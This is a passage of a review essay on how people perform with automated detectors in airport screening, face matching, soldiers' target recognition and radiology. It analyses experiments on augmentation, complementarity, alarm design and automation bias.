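In CASRA's *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023), manufacturers claimed detection rates above 80% for almost every kind of item, and often above 90%, with false alarm rates averaging below 5%. Each company used its own test items, so the figures aren't comparable with one another or with those for the simulated detectors in the experiments. They still suggest that the simulated detectors, with hit rates of 75% or less in several cases, were conservative by 2023.

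Airports are now considering giving the detector a larger role. In April 2026 Passenger Terminal Today reported that a weapon detector had received European certification. It is designed to let operators skip routine image review and concentrate on the bags it flags. Canada's airport screening authority, CATSA, is testing a similar arrangement in which officers see only the images that raise an alarm, according to its *Beyond the Checkpoint* (2026). CATSA expects this to focus officers' attention on the riskier images.

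It would also remove the human contribution that the 2025 experiment measured. With the detector in that experiment, a team whose screeners saw only framed images could have found at most 75% of the bombs, instead of more than 90%. Screeners could add much less to a detector with a hit rate of 95%. The decision should therefore depend on how often screeners find what the current detector misses, which an airport can measure by planting test items that its detector fails to flag.

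### Experts and novices looking for cooling towers

In research for nuclear inspectors, experience also changed how people responded when a simulated detector drew a wrong box. Besides their letter-search experiments, Gastelum and colleagues at Sandia asked people whether photographs contained a cooling tower with the curved, narrow-waisted shape common at nuclear power stations. Other images showed windmills, smokestacks or plumes of steam. The detector was right 80% of the time. Most participants were online workers, whom the researchers treated as novices, and a few specialized in the nuclear fuel cycle.

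Correct boxes helped the novices a great deal, but when the detector boxed the wrong object or missed a tower, the novices were less accurate than with no detector. They may not have been sure what this kind of cooling tower looks like, which would make it hard to reject a box around a smokestack.

The experts also did better with the detector than without it when it was right, including on images where it correctly drew no box, and no worse when it was wrong. So the detector improved their results overall, which is augmentation. If the experts were more than 80% accurate on their own, the team must also have outperformed the detector alone, but Gastelum and colleagues don't compare the two.

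The finding that errors didn't harm the experts is weak evidence, because such a small group can easily fail to show a modest loss. It does fit with the airport studies, where screeners resisted the detector's errors on the complete bombs they knew well but struggled with bare explosives and hidden devices. Knowing the particular target seems to protect people, so an experienced inspector looking at unfamiliar equipment may respond like a novice. Gastelum and colleagues expect this and suggest different detectors for different levels of experience.

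Results may not carry over from simple tasks to specialised ones either. *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks*, also from Sandia, compared a nuclear safeguards task with a general visual search. Having an aid, and each kind of error it made, affected performance differently in the two tasks. Sandia's encouraging results with letters are therefore only a rough guide to how inspectors would perform with satellite images or photographs of a nuclear plant.

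### Averaging the scores of face examiners and algorithms

Forensic face examiners compare photographs for police and courts, and can spend hours on a single pair. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates, Hu and colleagues (2018) gave 57 examiners three months to rate 20 difficult pairs on a seven-point scale, from certain that the faces belonged to different people to certain that they belonged to the same person. Four algorithms developed between 2015 and 2017 scored the same pairs.

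The researchers measured accuracy as the *area under the curve*, or AUC, which is the chance that a judge gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair showing the same person than to one showing two different people. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The median student scored 0.68, the median examiner 0.93 and the best algorithm 0.96.

Phillips and colleagues then put the algorithm's scores on the same scale as an examiner's ratings and averaged the two. With the best algorithm, this gave a median AUC of 1.0, higher than the examiner alone, the algorithm alone or two examiners averaged together. Examiners, algorithm and teams were all tested on the same cases, and the result shows complementarity between skilled professionals and an algorithm. Adding the weakest algorithm, from 2015, did not improve on a single examiner's accuracy.

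The gain is about what signal detection theory predicts. An AUC of 0.93 corresponds to a d′ of about 2.1, and 0.96 to about 2.5. If the two judges' errors are independent, averaging their scores should give a d′ of about 3.2 and an AUC of 0.99. With only 20 pairs, a median of 1.0 is hard to distinguish from that, and it doesn't mean the team would never make a mistake. AUC also measures only how well a judge orders the pairs, so somebody still has to choose the score above which two photographs count as a match.

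### Seeing the algorithm's answer first

In that experiment, the examiners never saw the algorithm's scores, and a formula combined their judgments with those scores. In practice, a person usually sees the machine's result and then decides. The volunteers in the face-matching experiments described earlier worked this way and did worse than their accurate aids did alone.

The two arrangements can give different results even when the team members are equally accurate in both. If half the pairs show the same person and neither judge leans towards either answer, the examiner, with a d′ of 2.1, would be right on about 85% of pairs alone, and the algorithm, with a d′ of 2.5, on 89%. Averaging their scores would bring the team to about 95%. If the examiner instead saw only the algorithm's answer of "same" or "different", and settled disagreements no better than a coin flip, the team would be right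 on 87%, worse than the algorithm alone.

Some of that loss comes from reducing a graded score to a yes or no, and the rest from the examiner using the answer inconsistently. A formula avoids that inconsistency by giving the algorithm the same weight in every case, even when the algorithm has failed for an obvious reason, such as a mislabelled photograph.

Seeing the algorithm's answer first can also change the human's judgment. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, showed volunteers pairs of faces labelled with an earlier decision about whether they matched. The labels biased the volunteers' answers towards that decision but didn't change how well they told matching pairs from non-matching ones. An examiner who has seen the algorithm's answer may therefore give a rating that already partly reflects it, and averaging that rating with the algorithm's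 score would count the same evidence twice.

Professionals have trouble comparing faces that an algorithm has chosen. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) studied a system that searches a passport database and returns a short list of similar faces for a person to check. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students, who made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Specialist facial examiners did better by about 20 percentage points. The task is hard because the algorithm has already removed everyone who looks clearly different, so the strangers who remain are the ones most easily mistaken for the right person. An officer's accuracy on randomly chosen pairs would greatly overstate their accuracy on these lists.

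The algorithms in both studies are now far behind the best. By 2025, the leading systems in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology failed to find the right person in only about one in a thousand searches of galleries of 12 million people. Those tests use mostly good-quality portraits, so the figure doesn't apply to the blurred security-camera stills that forensic examiners often receive.

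On good photographs, however, a simple average may now make a team less accurate than its better member, because equal weighting does this when the gap in skill is too wide. For the median examiner in the 2018 experiment, the gap becomes too wide when the algorithm's d′ passes about 5, or 99.4% accuracy on pairs of the same difficulty. A laboratory that wanted to keep averaging would need to give the examiner less weight. To set that weight, it would have to test current algorithms and its own examiners on the same difficult pairs.

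## Experiments with soldiers using automatic target marking

A soldier deciding whether to fire may have only seconds. Aided target recognition software picks out anything in a camera's view that resembles a person or a vehicle, and marks it with a box or a glow in the soldier's rifle sight, headset or drone video. According to Soldier Systems Daily's *C5ISR Center Research Connects Aided Target Recognition with Small UAS* (2025), US soldiers with small drones were still searching large areas for long periods by watching the video themselves in August 2025.

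Soldiers have to detect people and vehicles, including any the software missed, and then identify each one as friend, enemy or civilian. A box that shows only that somebody is there helps with detection but gives no information about identity, so researchers need to score detection and identification separately.

### Finding the target

In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017) had 28 soldiers detect and identify simulated people by day and by night, with and without a simulated detector. Motherboard's *Can soldiers trust guns that tell them where to shoot* describes the Canadian military simulator used in this research. Screens surround the soldier, and a display inside the sight of a modified rifle shows yellow boxes around some of the targets.

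Soldiers detected targets better with the detector than without it, especially at night, so the teams showed augmentation. The gain was probably larger at night because help is most useful when soldiers can't see well themselves. However, a real detector's camera might also work less well in the dark, which would shrink the gain.

Marks can also save a lot of time. Graybeal, Nguyen and Du Bosq (2019), in *Simulating Augmented Reality Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Target Acquisition Tasks*, asked 18 US soldiers to find the one person holding a rifle in an arc of unarmed people, using the controls of a simulated infrared sensor. Accurate marks cut the average search time by about 30% at the closest range and 60% at the farthest. At that farthest range, soldiers found the target within the 90-second limit in 81% of scenes without marks and in all scenes with accurate marks.

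The researchers also shifted some marks by one to four degrees to imitate a misaligned display. At the farthest range, marks one degree off saved about 31 seconds and marks four degrees off saved 23. In an earlier pilot with a smaller search area, however, marks four degrees off were hardly better than none at long range. Even the worst of these marks pointed near a real target. Marks on the wrong objects may be more harmful, since Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, found that such marks hurt civilians' searches more than missing marks did.

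Gardony and colleagues (2022), in *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*, found almost no benefit from automatic target marking. They analysed results from 40 male US soldiers (average age about 22) who guarded a checkpoint in virtual reality. In each trial, a virtual soldier walked towards the participant, with about ten civilians in view. The virtual soldier's uniform blended a friendly camouflage pattern with an enemy one, and the participant had to shoot the soldier or let him pass. The participant also had to report any civilian who appeared at a window. Each participant did the task without marks, with yellow boxes, and with a soft yellow glow that the researchers hoped would be less distracting.

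The marks didn't make participants look at the approaching soldier any sooner or change how often they confused friend and enemy. With boxes, participants let the soldier come slightly closer before deciding (25 metres, against 27 or 28 in the other two conditions). Participants reported 87.5% of the civilians at the windows, and neither kind of mark made a notable difference overall.

Participants found the glow more frustrating than having no marks, and several complained of eye discomfort. The glow may also have narrowed their attention. In the glow condition, they reported 90% of civilians who appeared at a random time but 81% of those who appeared only while the participant was looking at the soldier.

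These results are weak evidence about whether marks help in a harder search. The soldier always appeared in one of four places, which made finding him easy without help. The detector marked every approaching soldier, so nobody had to find one it had missed. The only unmarked person to look for was the civilian at the window, who kept moving and appeared in about four trials out of five. The detector also marked a third of the other civilians at random, so only about one mark in four was on the soldier.

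Two features of the analysis could also have hidden a benefit. In a third of the trials the uniform was a 51–49 blend, which participants judged correctly only half the time, so those trials had little chance of showing an improvement. The researchers also excluded trials in which the participant took more than five seconds to look at the soldier, and a mark might have helped most in those trials. But they excluded similar shares of trials with and without marks, so the exclusions probably didn't hide a large effect.

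### Telling friend from foe

The marks in the checkpoint experiment carried no information about which side a soldier was on. Reiner and colleagues made their marks informative in two conditions by making the detector more likely to box enemies in one and friends in the other. In a third condition, the detector had no such bias.

Suppose a soldier faces equal numbers of enemies and friends, and the detector boxes 90% of the enemies and 60% of the friends. A boxed person then has a 60% chance of being an enemy. An unboxed person has an 80% chance of being a friend, so in this case the absence of a box is the stronger evidence.

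The soldiers told friend from enemy better when targets were boxed, perhaps because the box left them more time to look. Like the volunteers in the dot experiments, they shifted their decision criterion in the direction of the detector's bias, but by too little. Hollands told Motherboard that participants who knew about the bias were more likely to follow it, and that detection improved whichever way the detector was biased.

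Following the bias helps only if the soldier also allows for who is likely to be there. On a street with nine friends or civilians for every enemy, only 14% of the same detector's boxes would be on enemies, assuming it boxed civilians at the same rate as friends. A soldier who had learned in training that a box usually means an enemy would be a danger to friends and civilians there.

Some armies can identify friendly soldiers electronically. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a report on a Canadian research project, describes a device on a rifle that sends a laser query to a transponder on another soldier's helmet. A reply identifies a friend, but no reply could mean an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder isn't working.

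The less reliable the transponders are, the less a missing reply indicates an enemy. Suppose a soldier meets 50 enemies and 50 friends, and 80% of the friends' transponders work. Sixty people don't reply, and 50 of them, or 83%, are enemies. If only half the friends' transponders work, the figure falls to 67%. It falls much further when civilians, who don't have transponders, are present. With 10 enemies, 45 friends and 45 civilians, and 80% of the friends' transponders working, only 16% of the people who don't reply are enemies.

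Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested whether people use this kind of aid better when they know how reliable it is. They calculated how ready to shoot an ideal participant would be with the aid, and compared this with what their participants did in a simulation. According to Bryant, participants had trouble estimating the aid's reliability, so they could easily trust a poor aid or neglect a good one. Telling them its true reliability led them to trust and rely on it appropriately.

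That result is more encouraging than those of the dot experiments, in which volunteers knew the aid's accuracy but still shifted their criterion too little. The soldiers in Reiner and colleagues' experiment also shifted too little, so telling soldiers an aid's reliability seems likely to help without fully solving the problem. In a follow-up to Wang and colleagues' work, participants distinguished friend from enemy better when a graphic faded as the aid became less reliable.

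Evidence that reliability matters comes from live-fire experiments as well as simulations. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, 12 military police soldiers took part in live-fire scenarios with an identification aid in their rifles. The aid was right either every time or 60% of the time. Its reliability significantly affected the results, as did goggles that dimmed the soldiers' view.

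### Showing soldiers an uncertain threat estimate

A more ambitious aid would estimate which side a person is on and show how sure it is. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) tested such an aid in the checkpoint task, using data from 29 of the 36 active-duty soldiers who took part. The approaching soldier always had a box around him. In two of the three conditions, a bar or a row of ten dots above the box also showed a threat estimate, from certainly friendly to certainly enemy. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the soldier came closer.

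The researchers expected the estimates to reduce errors, but found little evidence that they did. The estimates may instead have changed which errors people made. For the clearest uniforms, the shares of answers that were wrong were:

| Display | Near, answered "enemy" | Near, answered "friendly" | Far, answered "enemy" | Far, answered "friendly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box only | 10% | 34% | 18% | 38% |
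| Box and bar | 10% | 27% | 39% | 39% |
| Box and dots | 5% | 28% | 33% | 37% |

When the software marked targets with only a box, participants were cautious about calling anyone an enemy, and their "enemy" answers were wrong less often than their "friendly" answers. The researchers attribute this caution to military training against friendly fire. The caution disappeared with both threat displays when the approaching soldier started farther away. The researchers interpret this as greater trust in the software when the target was hard to see.

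A wrong "enemy" answer in this task means choosing to shoot a friendly soldier. The share of such answers rose from 18% with only the box to 33% with the dots. That increase would be alarming, but it may not be real, because the 95% intervals (6% to 34% and 20% to 47%) overlap a great deal. The estimate of 39% for the bar is even less certain, because it falls outside its own published interval of 1% to 22%.

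Participants also decided quickly, in 3.3 seconds on average, compared with 15.7 seconds in the 2022 experiment. The researchers had added points and a small chance that the enemy would shoot first. Since the threat estimate improved as the target approached, many participants probably acted on an early, poor estimate. The error rate on the clearest uniforms was 27%, compared with 6.6% in 2022. The two experiments differed in other ways, but haste probably explains part of the increase, and real soldiers may well be in a hurry too.

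### What the US Army's trials measured

Soldiers using target-recognition software with their drones identified a target and got rounds onto it in less than a minute, against an Army standard of five to eight minutes, according to Major General Brett Sylvia, who commanded the 101st Airborne Division. Army Times' *How in house tech and soldier tinkering is changing the Army* (2024) reports this figure, the most specific from the Army's own trials. Sylvia said that after processing data from one flight, the software can recognise a vehicle under camouflage netting on a later flight from an exposed wheel or bumper. It then drafts an order for artillery fire, which a person approves or rejects.

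This could be a military advantage, but it doesn't show how many vehicles the software missed or how many of its proposed targets were wrong. The drone can also assess the damage after a strike and propose another strike. If the same software that mistook a decoy for a tank assesses the damage, it may well repeat the mistake.

In November 2025, the 4th Infantry Division tested target recognition as part of a prototype command system. In *Army Deploys AI to Identify Tanks in Next-Gen C2 Prototype Experiments* (Edwards, 2025), Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, said his team had spent the previous week training the models. iHLS's *AI-Aided Target Recognition Tested for Next-Gen Command Prototype* reports that the models learned to recognise "hulks", old vehicles left on the range, label them as tanks and generate orders to fire. The exercise showed that the Army can connect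 a detector to the process for ordering fire, but it was an easy test of recognition if the models had trained on the same hulks.

The Army's drone project was at an earlier stage in 2025. The U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* lists its goals as reducing fatigue, improving awareness of the surroundings and helping soldiers make faster and more accurate decisions. Each goal needs its own measurement, since a soldier could become faster but less accurate. In December 2025, Heininger wrote in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* that AI's effect on soldiers and commanders near the front was "still taking shape". Measured results from 2026 are hard to find.

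### The missing score for the machine alone

None of the experiments with soldiers tested the machine alone, so they could show at most augmentation, meaning that soldiers did better with the aid than without it. The 2024 experiment couldn't show even that, because it had no condition without a mark. Omitting a machine-alone test may seem reasonable when a human will always pull the trigger. Jamieson told Motherboard that an aid can be useful without being as good as a soldier, provided that the soldier understands its weaknesses.

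Even so, researchers who simulate a detector could often calculate its score easily. In the 2024 experiment, they could have checked which side the threat estimate favoured when each participant decided. This would have shown whether participants did better or worse than the estimate.

A machine-alone score can also mislead. Graybeal and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was within half a metre of the target. Beyond about 29 metres, a mark that is one degree off misses by more than that, so the mark on its own would be scored as wrong. The published averages imply that soldiers with misplaced marks found about 99% of targets at the farthest range, against 81% for soldiers without marks. This is technically complementarity, but it doesn't show that a soldier can improve on a detector that has to find the target itself, because the researchers gave the system the target's location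 and then shifted the mark.

### Camouflage, decoys and an enemy who adapts

The simulated scenes left out much of what makes real targets hard to find. Graybeal and colleagues placed their figures on flat, open ground without buildings or vegetation. In the checkpoint experiments, camouflage made it harder to tell which side a soldier was on but didn't hide him. Real camouflage can hide a target from both the soldier and the camera, which makes their errors more correlated. In the 2022 experiment, the marks on civilians were random, so they were unrelated to what the participants found difficult.

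Decoys make a detector's marks less trustworthy even if the detector hasn't changed. Suppose it marks 90% of tanks and 90% of inflatable copies. If the enemy puts out three copies for every tank, only a quarter of the marks will be on real tanks. The soldier may not be able to correct these errors, because a good decoy looks like a tank to people too.

The enemy can also learn what the detector misses. Suppose it finds 90% of vehicles in the open and 40% of those under nets. If 10% of vehicles are under nets during testing, its hit rate will be 85%. If the enemy then puts nets over 80% of its vehicles, the hit rate will fall to 50%. Soldiers who know only the test result will rely on the detector too much. Wang and colleagues found a benefit from disclosing an aid's reliability, but that benefit depends on keeping the figure up to date.

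Identification has the same problem. In another Canadian experiment that Bryant describes, participants shot more friends when friends could also have a conspicuous feature that usually indicated an enemy. Bryant notes that this uncertainty is common when enemies blend in with civilians or allies carry unfamiliar equipment. A detector trained to recognise particular uniforms or weapons could make the same mistake and reinforce the soldier's error.

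Hollands told Motherboard that the Canadian team planned field trials with real weapons and detection algorithms. Such trials could test adaptation by letting an opposing force change its camouflage and decoys between runs. If the researchers also scored the soldiers alone and the detector alone on each run, they could see whether soldiers notice when the detector becomes less reliable, and whether they then rely on it less.

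## Experiments that vary what the user is shown and when

Most of the aids described so far gave a yes or no, or drew a box, before the person had judged the image. Designers can change what an aid shows and when, without improving the detector or retraining its users. They can show how sure the machine is, mark the target differently, explain the machine's answer, or withhold that answer until the person has given their own. The most valuable changes for complementarity are those that help people tell when the machine is right and when it is wrong.

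### Graded alarms

If a detector outputs only yes or no, its user can't tell a near-certain detection from one that barely crossed the threshold. A *likelihood alarm* adds levels in between, such as "warning" or "possibly safe", so users can concentrate on the uncertain cases.

In the dot experiments, the volunteers would have closed about 70% of the gap between their sensitivity and the optimum by making ideal use of a plain yes or no. A graded score could have closed only the remaining 30%.

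Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, used the same task and an equally accurate aid. Alongside its answer, the aid showed the strength of its evidence as a raw number, a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating, a verbal phrase, or a phrase with a graphic. Volunteers performed about equally well with all five formats, and no better than some of the least efficient rules predict. All five formats were graded, so the study compared ways to express a graded cue and did not test whether grading helps. In the researchers' 2017 experiments, ratings made no clear difference, which suggests that grading itself adds little.

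Older experiments with likelihood alarms had better results. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz had people do a tracking task while watching a numerical display for signals, and concluded that likelihood alarms could help them divide their attention. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, found that people made significantly fewer wrong decisions with a four-level alarm than with a three-level or binary one.

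The second task may explain the difference. Wiczorek and Manzey say in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* that a graded alarm should help people decide which alarms to check, so that they don't ignore them all or lose time checking every one. The dot volunteers had no other task and looked at every image anyway, so they had less use for that information. An analyst with a long queue of images is probably more like the people with two tasks.

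A yes-or-no alarm with a high threshold may work as well as a multi-level alarm. *Do we really need more stages?* compared several alarms in a two-task experiment, with a low-threshold yes-or-no alarm as the baseline. A four-level alarm and a high-threshold yes-or-no alarm both improved the team's sensitivity. The team missed the fewest targets with the high-threshold alarm, even though that alarm missed more targets by itself. Presumably people took its rarer alarms more seriously and checked more carefully when it was silent. This is evidence against Sandia's advice to lower detector thresholds, at least for people who are busy with another task.

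### Alarm types in a simulated subway

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested whether the best kind of alarm depends on how accurate the automated aid is. Graduate students searched X-ray images of bags for knives, guns, scissors and cutters, which appeared in 30% of the images. The simulated aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and Zhou told each student the figure. Every student used three kinds of alarm for 100 images each. A binary alarm showed "Danger" or "Safe". A likelihood alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe". An automated-decision alarm hid every image the aid classified as safe, so students rechecked only the rest.

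The share of bags with a forbidden item behind each message, calculated from the experiment's settings, was:

| Message | 70% accurate aid | 90% accurate aid |
|---|---|---|
| Binary: "Danger" | 50% | 79% |
| Binary: "Safe" | 16% | 5% |
| Likelihood: "Danger" | 69% | 89% |
| Likelihood: "Warning" | 41% | 43% |
| Likelihood: "Possible safe" | 20% | 22% |
| Likelihood: "Safe" | 9% | 2% |

With the binary alarm, students' d′ was about 70% higher than the aid's at the lowest aid accuracy, 41% higher at the middle accuracy and 11% higher at the highest, 90%. The likelihood alarm gave similar results with the two less accurate aids. But with the 90% aid, students' d′ was 1.87 with the likelihood alarm, compared with about 2.8 with the binary alarm and 2.56 for the aid alone.

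That last result is hard to explain, because the likelihood alarm contains all the information in the binary one. A student could have treated "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe". The fall in d′ also corresponds to roughly ten extra errors per 100 images, although only 16 in 100 carried either new message. Perhaps the extra levels made students doubt a good aid in general. But each accuracy level had only six students, so one or two people could have produced much of the effect.

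The comparison with the aid alone is also biased towards the teams. Zhou recruited 21 students and analysed data from 18, excluding one because he was less accurate than the aid. Excluding people for this reason makes the remaining teams more likely to beat the aid. The experiment had no unaided condition, so it can't establish complementarity. It supports little more than testing an alarm again after upgrading the detector.

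### Confidence ratings

A detector can show its confidence in each box as a number instead of a level. Jones, Trumbo and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Impact of Algorithm Confidence Ratings on Human Decision Making*, tested this at Sandia with a visual search task. They compared appropriate confidence values with values that were too high, too low, or random, and with no values.

Random values probably harmed performance. The other kinds probably maintained accuracy over time better than no values did. Surprisingly, appropriate values helped no more than those that were too high or too low.

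One possible reason is that people use confidence values to compare boxes. Suppose a detector typically gives 80% to its right boxes and 60% to its wrong ones. An overconfident version that gives 95% and 75% still ranks them the same way, and a user can learn to be wary of anything around 75%. Random values don't preserve the ranking. If this is correct, developers should worry less about whether boxes marked 80% are right 80% of the time and more about whether wrong boxes get lower values than right ones. An analyst who had to combine the number with other evidence would still need it to be accurate.

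Even informative confidence values may only change how willing people are to agree with an aid. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, asked 131 students to choose between two plans for sending an uninhabited vehicle on a mission. An aid that was right 75% of the time recommended one plan. About half the students also saw whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident.

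The confidence labels had no overall effect on accuracy, though students used them. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of its wrong advice and more of its right advice. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a similar problem in an earlier study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence were less prone to automation bias, but many said they always disagreed with the aid when its confidence was low, even though its advice was sometimes right.

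### Where the mark appears

Marking a suspected target on the image saves the user from matching separate information to the right place. Gastelum (2020) compared five displays in Sandia's letter search. Three marked the suspected T on the image with a box, a heat map or a shaded outline. The other two put a histogram or a sentence such as "The target is in the top left quadrant" beside the image. Marks on the image improved speed and accuracy more than information beside it.

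Across the displays, a correct cue raised accuracy on images with a T from 74% to more than 90% and cut the time for a correct answer from 4.3 seconds to less than 2.9. When the aid missed the T and marked another letter, accuracy fell about three percentage points below the unaided level, and correct answers took 4.9 seconds. The mark apparently drew people to the wrong letter first, much as misplaced frames did when people searched baggage for knives.

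Boxes also treat every region as either suspicious or not. Kneusel and Mozer (2016), in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, instead highlighted regions more strongly when the detector was more confident. People and detector together performed better with this shading than with boxes, on both artificial and natural images. A possible advantage of shading is that it gives some emphasis to a target just below the detector's threshold, which boxes would leave unmarked. This is one of the better results for graded cues, and unlike the dot task, it involved finding a target in a larger scene.

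A detector's boxes can show an object's class by colour, as well as its location. In *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search*, Deza, Surana and Eckstein used a real detector that drew red boxes around people it classified as armed and blue boxes around those it classified as unarmed. The 120 participants searched rendered outdoor scenes in two sessions. Some groups had the same condition in both, which let the researchers separate the effect of the boxes from that of practice.

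The boxes reduced false alarms among both stronger and weaker searchers. They had no significant effect on how often people failed to look at an armed person. Only weaker searchers showed a marginal reduction in how often they looked at an armed person and judged them harmless. Stronger searchers outperformed the detector, while weaker ones did worse than it even with its boxes. This difference is partly due to the grouping, because the researchers counted people as strong if they had found a larger share of the targets than the detector in their first session. Still, the stronger group's result looks like complementarity, since these people did better with the boxes than alone.

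### An arrow that people follow too readily

People may find it hardest to question the cue that is easiest to follow. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues had 56 students search a room containing 48 similar objects made of toy bricks. Before each search, the students studied a picture of the target for five seconds. They wore a headset that either gave no help or showed one of three cues: an arrow that always pointed towards the suspected target, a small map with the target's position marked, or a picture of the target that stayed in view.

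The cues were always right for half the students and wrong in two of every 12 searches for the others. In those searches, the target was missing from the room, and the arrow or map led to a similar object. The right answer was to report that the target wasn't there.

The arrow saved about ten seconds compared with searching with no cue, roughly the time needed to check half of the 48 objects at the researchers' estimate of 0.4 seconds each. Students were slightly slower with the map than with the arrow because they had to work out where a point on the map lay in the room. They were slower with the picture than with no cue.

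| | Arrow | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers when the cue was right | 89% | 80% |
| Correct answers when the cue was wrong | 13% | 43% |
| All searches with the less reliable cue (calculated) | 76% | 74% |

Unaided students were right about 65% of the time, so both cues helped overall. But students would have been right in 83% of searches by always following the less reliable arrow, so the cues produced augmentation without complementarity. Students with a perfect arrow were right 92% of the time, but could have reached 100% by always following it.

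Students did better on average with the arrow only because it was usually right. If they kept responding in the same way, they would answer correctly more often with the picture once the cue was wrong in more than about 23% of searches. The picture would also be the better choice at lower error rates if selecting the wrong object did much more harm than taking longer, as it might for a soldier choosing a target.

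The two cues weren't quite comparable, because in the searches with wrong cues the arrow was misleading while the picture still showed the true target. Students with the picture could compare it with a similar object and see the difference, while those with an arrow had to rely on memory. The result may therefore reflect having something to compare as much as how compelling an arrow is.

Warden and colleagues cite earlier military research with similar results. Soldiers saw a cue that was right 85% of the time, either as an arrow in a headset or on a hand-held display. They did better with the headset when the cue was right, but worse when it marked something that wasn't a target. The headset cue also made them more likely to overlook other, more important threats. Headset marks made little difference in the checkpoint experiment with soldiers, but the target there was easy to find.

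### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

People who see the machine's answer first may never form an opinion of their own. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for very experienced radiologists.

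Asking people to record a judgment first should protect them from this kind of influence. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this idea with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven of them saw a real AI's answers together with the X-ray. The other eight gave a provisional diagnosis, then saw the AI's answers and could revise their diagnosis.

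| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a provisional diagnosis | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% | |
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 90% | 94% |
| Hit rate | 84% | 83% | 82% |
| False alarm rate | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% | |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% | |

*Only findings on which radiologists could be expected to agree.

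Radiologists who judged the X-ray before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. The gain from following less wrong advice and the loss from following less correct advice nearly cancelled out, and the four-point advantage of judging first when the AI was wrong is within the margin of error. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, so the extra step didn't slow the radiologists down.

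The second group hardly used the AI, changing only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that disagreed with it. Their final accuracy must therefore have been within one percentage point of their accuracy before seeing the AI's output, so they are a fair stand-in for unaided radiologists. By that comparison, showing the AI's output immediately helped very little.

The overall accuracy figures also exaggerate the AI's advantage. Only 7% of the findings were present, so answering "absent" every time would have scored 93%. The hit and false alarm rates imply a d′ of about 2.5 for the AI, 2.4 for radiologists who saw its answers immediately and 2.3 for those who made their own judgments first. The AI differed mainly in reporting fewer findings, which raises accuracy when most are absent.

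A simple flag seems to have made radiologists more likely to report a finding. The screen showed the AI's confidence for every finding and added a red triangle if that confidence reached 60%. Among radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start, the share reporting a finding rose from 20% just below the threshold to 48% just above it. Among those who judged first, it rose from 25% to 40%. This second group had given nearly all their answers before seeing any triangles, so their rise must mostly reflect real differences between the X-rays. The triangle therefore seems to account for about 13 of the 28 points in the first group's rise. It had much less influence on findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because radiologists examined those more carefully.

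Earlier experiments on whether people should judge a case before seeing the AI's advice, mostly with members of the public, had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one in which judging first slightly improved predictions, another in which it made no detectable difference, and a third in which it led people to rely less on wrong advice.

### Keeping the two judgments separate

A stricter approach is never to show people the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined a rule in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen either answer breaks the tie. The researchers calculated how the rule would have performed on ten existing datasets, which contain more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions in colonoscopies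 and spotting faked videos.

The rule was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The way it settled disagreements explains why:

| | Person who sees the AI's advice | Separate tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|
| Sided with the AI when it was right | 34% | 71% |
| Sided against the AI when it was wrong | 80% | 47% |

People who had already formed a view tended to keep it. The tiebreakers had no earlier view of their own, so they agreed with the AI more often, including when it was wrong. This helped overall because, in the disagreements, the AI was right more often (21% of all cases) than it was wrong (13%).

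These averages imply that advised people settled about 52% of disagreements correctly and tiebreakers about 62%. Siding with the AI every time would also have settled about 62% correctly, so on average the rule seems to have brought teams up to the AI's level but not clearly above it. Results varied between datasets, and where advised people already outperformed the AI, the rule increased their lead.

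It also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, so part of its advantage may come from having two people. A fairer test would give the advised person a colleague as well. Berger and colleagues found that a skilled tiebreaker helped a great deal, but a poor one left the first person worse off than AI advice would have. They suggest using senior staff as tiebreakers, who would see only the disputed cases.

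### Explanations

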